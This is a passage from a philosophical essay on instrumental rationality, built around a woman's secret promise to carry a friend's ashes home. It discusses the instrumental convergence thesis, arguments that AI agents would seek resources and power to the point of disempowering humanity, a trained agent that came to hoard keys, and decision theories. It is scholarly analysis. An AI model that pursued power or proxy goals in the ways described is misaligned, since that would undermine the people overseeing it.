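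Instrumental value is therefore a stored result in a calculation about probabilities, and the agent needs no separate desire for the means. An agent that cared only about leaving many descendants would eat because eating serves that end, just as a shopper opens a car door to get to the shop. Yudkowsky noticed that people lose sight of this in abstract discussion and suppose that the agent would starve unless someone also gave it a desire to eat. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) connects the point to Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which a means is necessary only if the end is to come about.

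### When Ada should stay at home

Ada may not know the chances for each stage. If p is the probability that the whole journey succeeds, then:

EU(go) = p × 0.7 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.7p

EU(stay) = 0.3

She should go only if 0.7p is more than 0.3, that is, if p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold depends on her utilities, so an agent who cared less about the promise would need a higher p, and one who didn't care about it at all would never go. This calculation treats a failed attempt as no better than a broken promise. If Ada thought that having tried was worth 0.2 by itself, her expected utility from going would be 0.2 + 0.5p, and any p above 0.2 would be enough.

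The threshold applies only while she can still keep the money. Once she is in the capital, she can't get the 10,000 back, so she is comparing 0.7p with 0 and should take the bus if it has any chance of getting through, even one in ten. If the airline offered her a full refund at that point, she would need a better than 3/7 chance of completing the last stage.

Suppose the crematorium phones before she has paid for anything. It has mixed up two urns, and hers contains a stranger's ashes. She could still get the urn to the village, but this would no longer put Ben there. The value of going drops from 0.504 to 0, so she unpacks. Her end hasn't changed, so we would expect her to look for the right urn, just as the shopper turned to pizza. Someone who wanted to make the trip for its own sake would still go.

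If Ada only suspects a mix-up, the same arithmetic puts a price on finding out. Say she thinks there is an even chance that the ashes are Ben's. Going is then worth 0.5 × 0.504 = 0.252, which is less than 0.3, so without more information she should stay at home. But suppose she can phone the crematorium for free. Half the time she will learn that the ashes are Ben's and make the journey, and half the time she will learn that they aren't and keep her money:

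EU(phone first) = 0.5 × 0.504 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.402

The call is worth 0.102 to her, although she has no interest in a crematorium's records for their own sake.

### Means that outlive their purpose

An agent that recalculated every value at every step would drop a means as soon as it stopped serving an end. In *Lost Purposes*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no expected utility without utility." People do carry on with pointless means in some circumstances, but he rarely saw them lose track of plans they had made themselves. For example, nobody who knows that the chocolate is gone keeps opening and shutting a car door.

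When several people divide up a plan, their actions often stop serving its original purpose. Yudkowsky imagined someone who is paid each time they open a car door, because door openings are easy to measure, and who doesn't care whether the driver ever reaches the supermarket. His real examples include a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and another that reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. He also cited a survey in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80% of teachers of younger children reported spending less than an hour a week on science. He understood the cause to be official tests that took up nearly all the classroom time. Each person in such a system may be choosing sensible means to their own ends, such as a fee or a good report, while nobody is pursuing the purpose the system was meant to serve.

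A single person can also lose a purpose if they learned the means from someone else. A student of swordfighting may know when to parry without knowing why, and so fail to notice when the usual parry won't work.

Training by reward can turn a means into an end. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a computer agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and in environments with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. As long as most keys soon open a chest, rewards for opening chests do little to correct an agent that also values keys. Thorstad expects systems trained on most areas of human knowledge to be less prone to this, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is only weak reassurance, because an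 agent may be able to explain why something is a mistake and still do it, as many smokers do.

A critic might compare Ada to the shopper collecting keys. Keeping promises usually earns trust, and she may be acting from a habit she formed when trust was at stake. But the shopper puts the keys away on hearing about the earthquake, whereas Ada already knows that nobody will trust her more for making this journey. If she thinks about that and still goes, either the habit is very strong or keeping her word has become an end for her, even if it began as a way to earn trust.

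### Means that serve almost any end

Some means serve many different ends. A mourner, a mountaineer and a smuggler who want to reach Ben's village all need money and a passport, and they all need to stay alive until they get there.

Philosophers used the idea that some things are useful whatever one's ends long before anyone applied it to machines. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives several examples, including two that support cooperation. On one common reading, Kant argued that people have reason to help each other because anyone, whatever their ends, will sometimes need help. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life.

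In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the claim as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and goal preservation.

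Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent might struggle to resist. Nobody feels a drive to fill in a tax return, he pointed out, but most people do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with their other ends. He combined the convergence thesis with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is close to Hume's view that reason doesn't fix ends. If the claim is right, an observer can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence. Convergence was supposed to allow some predictions anyway, because even an agent with very strange ends would need resources.

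### What randomly chosen desires would favour

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow pointed out that Bostrom's statement starts with what would be useful for an agent to have and moves to what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he would probably fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

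To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagined a perfectly rational agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represented its desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could be. Each number is independent of the others, has the same average as they do, and is as likely to fall above that average as below it. Gallow then asked which acts the agent would probably choose.

With two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more, some acts are more likely to be favoured than others. Suppose that one act leads to a single world for certain and another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of two random utilities, so it tends to be less extreme. If the utilities follow a bell curve, as Gallow also assumes, its spread is about 0.71 times that of the certain act. The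 certain act is therefore more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst. The effect may be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow found two other biases, one towards goal preservation and one towards acts that leave more choices for later. The second appears in a game where the agent can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the game can't end in any other way, the first prize is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day nine times out of ten. But the same bias can favour risking death over staying alive. Gallow described a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which any survivor gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices,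 so, other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected to his use of the result about pairs. The result shows that no particular plan has an advantage over any other, but Bostrom's thesis is about what good plans have in common. In the prize game, any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, yet nine of the ten begin with waiting. Similarly, most of the best plans might begin by improving the agent's technology. Gallow replied that the bias towards later choices would favour such plans and the bias against leaving things to chance would count against them, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter then proposed a version that removed both biases, with no uncertainty and the same number of actions throughout, in which better technology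 made each action ten times as powerful. The objection is logically sound, but it depends on better technology being available in the environment and worth the time.

### More likely than what?

Sharadin raised a more basic problem about what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the act makes the goal more likely, but that requires something to compare the act with. If we compare it with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the post as long as they don't pester the department.

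Comparing the goal's probability before and after the act doesn't work either. Sharadin imagines an academic who will publish regularly with probability 0.88, sporadically with probability 0.1 and never with probability 0.02. The chances of getting tenure are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001 respectively. Before the academic decides, the overall chance of tenure is:

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

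Deciding to publish sporadically would lower that to 0.75, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than never publishing.

Sharadin solves this problem by treating every claim about promotion as a comparison between two acts. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. For example, publishing sporadically promotes the goal of getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

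Bostrom's claim about resources is then incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the agent would do instead of acquiring vast resources. Acquiring vast resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few agents face that choice. Acquiring vast rather than moderate resources does nothing for many goals. Sharadin's example is buying a stick of gum at the corner shop, which a person with a dollar can do as surely as a person with a million. Ada would benefit from having far more than 10,000, because she could hire a helicopter and avoid the mountain road, but after a certain point more money wouldn't improve her chances. Sharadin argues that a rival definition, on which an act promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to matching it, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

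His argument is convincing for goals that an agent can fully achieve with modest means, but less so for a goal with no natural limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, where more computers always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect most of a superintelligent agent's goals to be like this. This is a fair criticism of a thesis meant to hold for any goals, but it doesn't settle what a particular agent will want.

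### Power as a range of possible outcomes

Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, and asks how an agent with random utilities would choose between two branches of a decision tree. His assumptions about randomness are weaker than Gallow's. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He compares the branches in four ways:

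| What the more powerful branch offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other branch offers, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| Every lottery that the other branch offers, with room to vary each one in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Every lottery that the other branch offers and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
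| The same with room to vary in any direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

Relabelling lets us compare branches that lead to different outcomes. A café that serves tea or coffee offers more than one that serves only juice, in the sense that if we swapped "tea" for "juice" on the first café's menu, it would offer everything the second does. A particular customer may still prefer the second café because they want juice.

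Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of branches by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof holds for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, one branch might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first branch by ruling out the bad outcome, but at most 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for only one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets at most 1/3 in the first branch and 1/2 in the second. We therefore need to know something about an agent's ends to know which branch gives it more useful power.

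Some items on Bostrom's list are better supported under Tarsney's definitions. Tarsney links information to a theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as with Ada's phone call. He also seems to disagree with Gallow, who found no general bias toward survival. Tarsney argues that survival offers every lottery that death does, and usually more, because a dead agent can affect nothing and a living one could get the same result by doing nothing.

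The two results depend on different descriptions of the outcomes. Tarsney's argument works only if the agent dying and the agent living but doing nothing count as the same outcome, which he acknowledges is an idealisation. Gallow usually counts them as different, because an agent might care which happens. Ada's outcomes are whole histories, and no history runs through two branches of a tree, so one branch can never offer every outcome that another does. This means that only the third of Tarsney's four comparisons can rank two branches. That comparison supports only the claim that a random agent chooses the more powerful branch at least half the time.

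Tarsney's argument is stronger for an agent with a chance of nearly absolute power, by which he means the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly anything would serve such an agent's goals better than this power, whatever those goals are. In a world of many rivals, seeking power is risky and closes off options such as a quiet private life, so convergence is much less useful for predicting what agents there will do.

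### Agents with several ends

A means can serve nearly all of an agent's ends and still not be worth using, because it would do too much damage to the others. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Like Gallow, he separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that the leading arguments don't establish this.

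Ada is a small example of this. Money would help with almost anything else she might want to do, so keeping it has a utility of 0.3 for her. She gives it up because the promise matters more to her. An observer who expected her to keep the money because it is useful would be wrong, even though she is instrumentally rational and agrees that it is useful.

These criticisms don't refute the claim that many of the same means are useful for very different ends. They also don't rule out a modest bias towards keeping options open, which Gallow and Tarsney both derive from random desires when other things are equal. The stronger prediction, that agents with almost any ends will try to acquire as many resources or as much power as they can, needs further premises about the agents' ends, what they would give up in the attempt and how likely it is to succeed. Bostrom's thesis doesn't supply those premises,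 which may be true of only some agents.

Convergence also limits what we can infer about an agent's end from its actions, because an action that almost any end would lead to is very weak evidence for any particular one. When Ada renews her passport and moves her savings into her current account, she could be a mourner, a mountaineer or a smuggler. Paying 10,000 to take an urn to a remote village is more informative, because few ends would give anyone a reason to do it.

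## Whether keeping a promise to the dead serves the agent's other ends

Ada's journey might serve an end that has nothing to do with Ben. Suppose Ada doesn't care where his ashes lie and doesn't care about keeping her word for its own sake. She could still do well to make the journey if she would lose something else by staying at home, and she values that thing more than the money.

### What secrecy removes

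*The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, by the British philosopher W. D. Ross, lists four bad effects that his critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge attributed to broken promises. The promisee loses the benefit and feels disappointed, the promiser loses some reputation and so some power to cooperate with others, and society loses some confidence that people will keep promises. In his desert island story, Smart added two effects on the promiser's own mind.

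| Effect of breaking the promise | What remains of it in the ashes case |
|---|---|
| Ben loses what Ada promised him | A cost to Ada only if she cares about Ben |
| Ben feels disappointed | Nothing, because he never finds out |
| Ada's reputation suffers | A small risk that the secret comes out |
| People trust promises less | Nothing, unless the secret comes out |
| Ada feels guilty, or has to lie | The guilt, but no lies, because nobody will ask |
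| Ada's habit of keeping promises weakens | A slight effect |

(Philosophers dispute whether a dead man can lose anything at all, but if Ada is indifferent to Ben, his loss gives her no reason either way.)

Smart acknowledged that his own secret might come out, for instance if a note washed ashore in a bottle. If Ada's chance of exposure is one in a hundred, her loss from exposure would have to reach 1,000,000 to justify spending 10,000 to avoid the risk. Smart also thought that people who found him out would be right to condemn him even though he had done the right thing, because condemning promise-breakers does good in general. Although other people would therefore have a reason to punish Ada if they caught her, that gives her no reason to travel when they almost certainly won't catch her.

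Ross doubted that even a public breach does much harm to general confidence. Pickard-Cambridge had predicted that credit would collapse within six months if people stopped disapproving of broken promises. Ross replied that the effect of a single breach was a different question, because one breach rarely makes people approve of breaches in general. A flagrant breach may even strengthen their disapproval. He thought Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' belief that states should observe treaties.

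Ross also considered a man who promises a friend a small service, with no one else knowing, and then falls so ill that performing it would be painful. If only effects matter, the man just has to compare his own pain with his friend's. Ross objected that every such promise would then contain a hidden condition that I will do this only if doing it is less bad for me than my failure would be for you. Ben will feel nothing no matter what Ada does, so a deathbed promise with that condition would never commit her to spending money.

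Guilt is harder to dismiss, because some people would pay 10,000 for the journey to avoid years of it. But if peace of mind was all Ada wanted, and a therapist could rid her of the guilt for 500, she would see the therapist and keep the other 9,500. It is also unclear why she would feel so guilty, since people usually feel guilty about failing someone because they mind having failed them. If she cared about neither Ben nor her word, her guilt could only be left over from her upbringing, like a lapsed Catholic's unease about eating meat on a Friday.

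Suppose Ada's habit of being reliable will bring her benefits worth 100,000 over the rest of her life. Protecting that habit would justify the journey only if one secret lapse destroyed at least a tenth of that value, and Smart expected the damage to be slight. His other reason for sticking to rules was that people miscalculate in their own favour, as when an unhappily married man exaggerates his own misery and underestimates the harm a divorce would do to his children. Ada would save 10,000 by staying at home, so she should distrust her conclusion that doing so is harmless. But if she cares only about herself, it is hard to see what she could have overlooked apart from guilt and habit.

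### A custom that would protect her own last wishes

Ada will die too, and she may want someone to carry out her own wishes. A commenter raised this reason in response to Austin Chen's *What We Owe the Past*, an online essay which argues that living people have obligations to the dead. He felt no obligation to carry out his parents' last wishes if he disagreed with them, but could see a point in upholding a norm of honouring such wishes, in case he had some of his own. He doubted that this would work very well. Someone with goals that will outlast them would probably do better to pursue those goals directly or persuade other people to share them.

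Another commenter thought this exception covered a great deal. People earn and invest partly because they can leave their wealth to children or foundations, and a government that confiscated every estate at death would remove that incentive. This is a good argument for enforcing wills, but it depends on people being able to see others enforce them. A third commenter said he wouldn't expect his treatment of his elders to affect how his children later treated him if they weren't watching. Nobody is watching Ada, so her journey doesn't help sustain the custom.

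The explanation also assumes the kind of desire it was supposed to avoid. Ada believes that death is the end, so if she wants people to honour her last wishes, she wants something to happen that she will never know about. That desire needs explaining as much as her desire for Ben's ashes to reach his village. She might want only the comfort of expecting people to honour her wishes, but that comfort depends on what she believes about other people, and her secret journey gives her no new evidence about them.

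People who defend a custom often ask what would happen if everyone broke it. Smart borrowed a distinction from the philosopher A. K. Stout between two versions of this question. The causal version is whether my act will lead others to do the same, and Smart said we can ignore it when the promise is secret. The hypothetical version is how bad things would be if everyone did the same, whether or not they will. An agent pursuing her own ends has no use for the hypothetical version unless her choice is connected to other people's choices by something other than example. According to several theories of rational choice, such connections exist, or they don't matter because an agent should choose whole plans.

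### Ben's water

A promise can also be useful because of what other people do when they expect someone to keep it. Suppose Ada and Ben are lost in a desert, and Ben is dying of an injury. He has some water, worth 100 units of utility to Ada, but will share it only if he predicts that she will keep a promise to take his ashes home, which would reduce her utility by 10. His prediction is correct with probability q, whether or not she would keep the promise. If he predicts that she would break it, she gets no water and makes no promise.

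EU(being a keeper) = q × (100 − 10) + (1 − q) × 0 = 90q

EU(being a breaker) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 100 = 100(1 − q)

Being a keeper is better when 90q is more than 100(1 − q), which means q is above 100/190, or about 0.53. Ben therefore needs to judge Ada correctly only slightly more than half the time. The threshold rises the more the journey reduces Ada's payoff. If it reduced her payoff by 50, Ben would have to be right about 67% of the time, and if it reduced it by 90, about 91% of the time.

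Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow a rule when one knows that breaking it would have better results. He compared someone who does this to a sailor who follows an almanac that is right 99% of the time, even after working out his position by a perfectly reliable method and finding that the almanac is wrong this time. The comparison fits the secret journey better than the desert, because Ben gives water to people who he thinks will keep their promises, while a sailor's trust in his almanac doesn't improve conditions at sea.

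### After the rescue

Ada drinks the water, Ben dies, and rescuers bring her home with his ashes. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it will cause. Nothing Ada does now can change the fact that she drank the water, so keeping the promise leaves her with 100 − 10 = 90 and breaking it leaves her with 100. The theory recommends breaking it, however good a judge of character Ben was. But if he was a good judge, he would have foreseen this. When q is 0.9, someone who would break the promise expects 10, and someone who would keep it expects 81. A causal decision theorist who thought about this before Ben made up his mind would give up as much as 71 for a device that forced her to keep the promise, because she would otherwise break it.

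Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, Parfit's hitchhiker, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take a dying traveller to the city only if the traveller agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The traveller values being rescued at $1,000,000. If the driver is equally good at recognising both kinds of traveller, those who would pay can expect about $989,000 and those who wouldn't can expect $10,000. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how good the news would be that one had done it, does no better than causal decision theory. Once travellers are in the city, paying would only be news that they were losing $1,000, so they wouldn't pay.

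Many decision theorists accept this result. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, calls it standard lore that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In one of his examples, a man is better off paying a blackmailer because exposing her would also expose him. If he were irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would have less reason to blackmail him. On this view, Ben rewards people who will later act irrationally, and a rational Ada is just unlucky to have met him.

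The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in 1986 that it can be rational to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with people who will do the same, even when cheating would pay. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that such a person gains from the opportunities she gets, not from the choices she makes once she has them. Others exclude a "straightforward maximiser", who cheats whenever it pays, from arrangements that would have benefited her. In a repeated game, both kinds of player may cooperate early on, when cheating would provoke retaliation, but only the constrained maximiser cooperates in a round that both players know is the last. Ada's journey is like that last round, because Ben can no longer respond.

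Gauthier's argument has a gap, because a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are mistakes. A nervous climber might climb better if she became convinced that ropes never break, but she would still be wrong to trust a frayed one. McClennen tried to close the gap with what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans, adopts the best one available and carries it out. In the desert, Ada would most like to get the water and then stay at home, but that plan isn't available if Ben can tell what she intends. She therefore accepts the water and makes the journey, because that is the best plan available.

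*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) formalises this argument in a game where two players first decide whether to accept a contract and then whether to perform it. A resolute player complies because her plan to comply makes the other player willing to agree, even though she could gain by exploiting him once he had accepted. The argument excludes only strong forms of exploitation, and without help from institutions it may not favour full compliance over partial compliance. Ada might plan to send the urn by post for 2 instead of carrying it for 10. If Ben would have shared his water with someone who planned that, resolute choice gives her no reason to do more.

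Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Under their functional decision theory, the agent should choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. Ben's prediction comes from a model of how Ada decides, so both of them are computing the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they must give the same answer. When Ada imagines deciding to stay at home, she must also imagine that Ben's model predicts this and that Ben probably keeps his water. She therefore compares 90q with 100(1 − q) again, and makes the journey if q is above 0.53.

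She does this even though she knows that she has already had the water. Updateless versions of the theory make this explicit. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation she may meet, as if she didn't yet know which one she was in. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had. They object that causal decision theory recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas of this kind but keep using it in those that have already begun. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

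Functional decision theory requires the agent to reason about what would follow from an impossibility, because a fixed function can't give a different output from the one it gives, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something else. Yudkowsky and Soares call this technical problem the theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do such reasoning. They also suggest caution about intuitions in favour of paying the driver, because refusing would mean betraying someone who saved your life. Similarly, if we feel that Ada owes Ben the journey because he gave her his water, we may be imagining her as grateful, although the example assumes that she cares only about herself.

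### Trading with people who are already dead

Some writers have extended this reasoning from people the agent knew, as Ben knew Ada, to the dead in general. Chen's essay imagines a conservationist whose grandchildren laugh at her will in 2100. They use the trust fund she left for saving rainforests to wipe out nearly every species except six very cute ones and whatever provides their food. Chen suggests that some ways of honouring past people's wishes take little effort, such as visiting their graves and upholding their wills. He applies the same idea to his own past. At 17 he committed to attending Catholic mass every week, and at 27 he still nearly always goes, although his relationship with the church has become more complicated. He goes partly because he wants his 37-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously.

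A friend who read a draft compared this to acausal trade, in which two parties who can't influence each other each do something for the other because each can predict what the other will do. A commenter then applied the idea to the dead, arguing that past people were more likely to take our preferences into account if they expected us to honour theirs, so there should be many opportunities for trade between generations. The commenter cited timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and was unsure how much difference the argument should make, but doubted that it should make none. In effect, the argument applies the reasoning about Ben's water to people separated by centuries. People in the past planted woods and built libraries partly because they trusted later generations to respect their wishes, and whether they were right depends on what we do.

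The argument is weakest where it assumes that the dead predicted what we would do. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a prediction that depends on how someone decides from a mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A farmer who planted oaks in 1700 because he liked oaks made no prediction about us, so nothing he did depends on whether we honour his wishes. Some of the dead, such as those who wrote wills, did think about posterity, but they mostly relied on courts and executors. Very few of them could have formed any view about what someone like Ada would do in secret.

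Another commenter replied that such informal arguments easily become "reference class tennis", in which each side chooses whichever group of decision-makers supports its conclusion. Suppose a past benefactor did have a rough expectation about how later people would treat the dead. Ada's decision might represent those of everyone who has made a promise to a dying person, or only those of people who could break one undetected. If the benefactor was thinking of public promises, Ada could keep those and break her secret one without making his expectation less accurate.

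Several commenters objected that we can't affect the dead at all, and one pointed out that our actions can change the lives of future people. Someone else answered that nobody controls anybody in acausal trade, so this difference weakens the argument without refuting it. That reply works for a past person who modelled our reasoning, as Ben does in the desert, but not for the many who didn't. Another commenter said past people had their chance to influence us, and "they don't get extra control over me" just because they hoped to have it.

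Chen's argument is stronger for past selves. Ada will remember whether she kept her resolutions, and if she often breaks them she will find it harder to rely on new ones. But this is an ordinary effect of her habits on her future, and it can be explained without any trade with the past.

One commenter also gives an example in which the promisee's death seems to make no difference. A friend who is out of town asks you to mow an old neighbour's lawn. You agree because you like the friend, who has done you favours, and you mow the lawn even though the friend will never find out. The commenter asked why it should matter if the friend then died. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks death cancels every reason for keeping a promise. But the example depends on affection and gratitude, so it can't explain why someone who cared nothing for Ben would carry his ashes home.

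### What this leaves of the journey

Since Ben could judge Ada's character, we can ask how much he would have had to give her for the reasoning about the water to justify a journey that costs 10,000. Let B be the value of any help that he would have withheld if he had expected her to break the promise. Being a keeper is better if:

q × (B − 10,000) > (1 − q) × B, so B > 10,000 × q / (2q − 1)

B would have to be more than 11,250 if Ben judged people like Ada correctly 90% of the time, and more than 30,000 if he was right 60% of the time. Help that he gave her because he liked her doesn't count, however large it was. The ashes case mentions no help that depended on the promise, and a dying man who asks a last favour seldom has much left to withhold. Even if functional decision theory is the right theory, it therefore gives a selfish Ada little or no reason to travel.

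Resolute choice doesn't give a selfish Ada a reason to keep the promise, because it only explains why she would carry out a plan that was worth adopting. She had nothing to gain from Ben, so her best plan would have been to refuse the promise, or to make it and then stay at home. Her remaining reasons are guilt, habit and the small risk of exposure. These could easily justify keeping a cheap promise, such as putting flowers on a grave in her own town, but they justify spending 10,000 only if her guilt would be severe and she has no cheaper way to get rid of it.

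Policy reasons could still have mattered earlier in her life. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Duncan MacIntosh argues that an agent who would benefit from others' trust should change what she cares about. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners can each shorten their own sentence by informing on the other, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both inform. Prisoners who promise each other silence must come to care more about keeping promises than about minimising their time in jail. McClennen's account comes close to this, because he says a resolute agent never acts against her preferences at the time of choice. She prefers to carry out the plan, even if she would prefer a different outcome when considering the outcomes separately.

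If Ada changed in this way because other people could reward her for it, the change would also affect how she treats Ben, who can't. She would then make the secret journey because she cares about keeping her word, so keeping it would be one of her ends.

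## Actions that serve none of the agent's ends

Suppose we have gone through everything Ada wants and found nothing that the journey serves. She would feel no guilt at home, and she isn't protecting a useful habit. Keeping her word isn't on our list of her ends either, so her utilities depend only on the money, at 0.3 if she keeps it and 0 if she spends it:

EU(go) = 0

EU(stay) = 0.3

Ada goes anyway. An onlooker could conclude that she has made a mistake, or that the list of her ends left something out. The list could also be complete and her choice sensible, in which case choosing sensibly involves more than pursuing ends.

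### Mistakes

The simplest mistake would be a false belief. Ada says that death is the end, but grieving people sometimes act as if it weren't. In *Expressive Actions*, Bennett (2016) gives Sartre's example of a person who lashes out in anger because she thinks, though only "magically", that this will destroy the demands overwhelming her. The philosopher Peter Goldie's view allows a milder reading, on which she does what she wishes she could do. Ada might likewise carry the urn as though Ben were on his way home, without believing that he is. We would suspect that she did believe it if she bought him a seat for the journey.

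Habit is an unlikely explanation because people usually abandon a means once they notice it is pointless, as the shopper with the car keys does. Ada has to withdraw her savings, book a flight and wait for a bus in the capital, so she has plenty of time to notice.

The remaining possibility is weakness of will, acting against one's judgement of what would be best. It usually leads people towards something easy or pleasant, like another drink, and a bus ride across the mountains is neither easy nor pleasant. But it can also lead people to do something admirable. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. If Ada is weak-willed in this way, she thinks she should stay at home, and she would be relieved if the airline cancelled her flight and refunded the fare.

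Calling an act a mistake requires evidence beyond our failure to explain it, though some statistical models of choice treat all unexplained acts as random error. Ada might, for example, give up a belief behind her journey when someone corrects it, or regret the journey when she comes home. If instead she goes over the facts calmly, makes the journey and is glad afterwards, the only remaining evidence of a mistake is that the journey serves none of the ends we listed for her, and our list may be wrong.

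### Writing the promise into the outcome

We can correct the list by counting "promise kept" as part of the outcome. If it adds 0.7 to Ada's utility, as it did when we measured her preferences with lotteries, the journey is worth 0.7 and staying at home 0.3, so she was maximising expected utility when she went.

The correction is suspiciously easy, because a similar one would work for any act. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised a version common in economics. If a person chooses x when y is available, economists say that she has "revealed" a preference for x, and they define her utility as a number that represents such preferences. With these definitions, he wrote, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency." An egoist, a raving altruist and a class-conscious militant all count as maximising their own utility. Sen noted that Joseph Butler was already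 arguing against this approach in the 1720s.

The economist Paul Samuelson had replied that the theory isn't meaningless, since people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent. Sen agreed, but said that inconsistency is hard to establish. People like variety, so someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday hasn't contradicted herself, and over longer periods her tastes may change. He thought a poll of economists would almost certainly find some who believed the theory was unfalsifiable, some who believed it hadn't yet been falsified, and some who believed it was patently false.

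Redescribing outcomes threatens to remove even the test of consistency. John Broome, who devised the example of the man singing in the burning hotel, illustrated this with a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down a mountain would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. We can straighten them out by distinguishing two ways of staying at home:

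home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

This seems reasonable in Maurice's case, since cowardice is a real difference between the two evenings at home. But the same method can be applied to someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, for no reason at all. If "apple instead of banana" and "apple instead of cherry" are different outcomes, and likewise for the other fruits, her three choices concern three separate pairs of outcomes, so her preferences are no longer circular. The same is true of the traveller who keeps paying for taxis from city to city. Transitivity then no longer rules out anything that anyone might do.

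Broome replied that we may count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to avoid an evening at home, Maurice's evening at home can count as two different outcomes. The fruit-eater has no such reason to divide up her apple outcome, so it counts as one and her preferences are irrational after all. Broome thought this was a problem for Humeans, who wanted rationality to require only consistency. On his account, we can't tell whether someone's preferences are consistent until we know which preferences are reasonable.

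The restriction reopens the question that redescribing Ada's outcomes was supposed to settle. "Ashes in the village, as she promised" and "ashes in the village, with no promise" count as different outcomes only if it is sensible to care about a promise to a dead man. Smart, who said that an ultimate attitude in favour of a rule smacked of superstition, might have refused to separate them, which would return Ada's utilities to 0 and 0.3.

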